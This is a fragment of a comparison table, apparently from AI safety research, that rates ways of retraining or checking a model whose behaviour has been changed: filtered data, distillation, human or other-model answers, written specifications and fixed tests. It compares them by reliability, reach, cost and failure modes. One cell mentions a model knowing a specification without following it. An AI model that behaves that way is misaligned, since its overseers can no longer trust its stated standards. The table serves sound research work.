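| Model trained without the unwanted data | High | Broad | Low if filtered before the first run, very high afterward | Can still use the knowledge if a prompt supplies it, and may lack a standard of good conduct |
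| Fresh or weaker model trained on the changed one's outputs | Partial, since the outputs still come from the old model | Broad, if the training text is varied | Low for skills learned in RL, high for pretraining | Inherits flaws that the outputs carry |
| Human answers | High | Limited to what the examples teach | High | Human errors and gaps |
| Another model family's answers | Fairly high | Limited to what the examples teach | Low to moderate | The other family's flaws, and forgetting caused by unfamiliar text |
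| Written specification | High, but lower if the old model interprets it | Broad for conduct, narrow for skills | Moderate | Misreading, or knowing the document without following it |
| Checkable contexts | High for the checked answers | Other versions of the same tasks | Moderate | Carries over a poor or irrelevant standard |
| Fixed tests | High | Almost none | Low to run, sometimes high to build | Misses whatever they don't measure |
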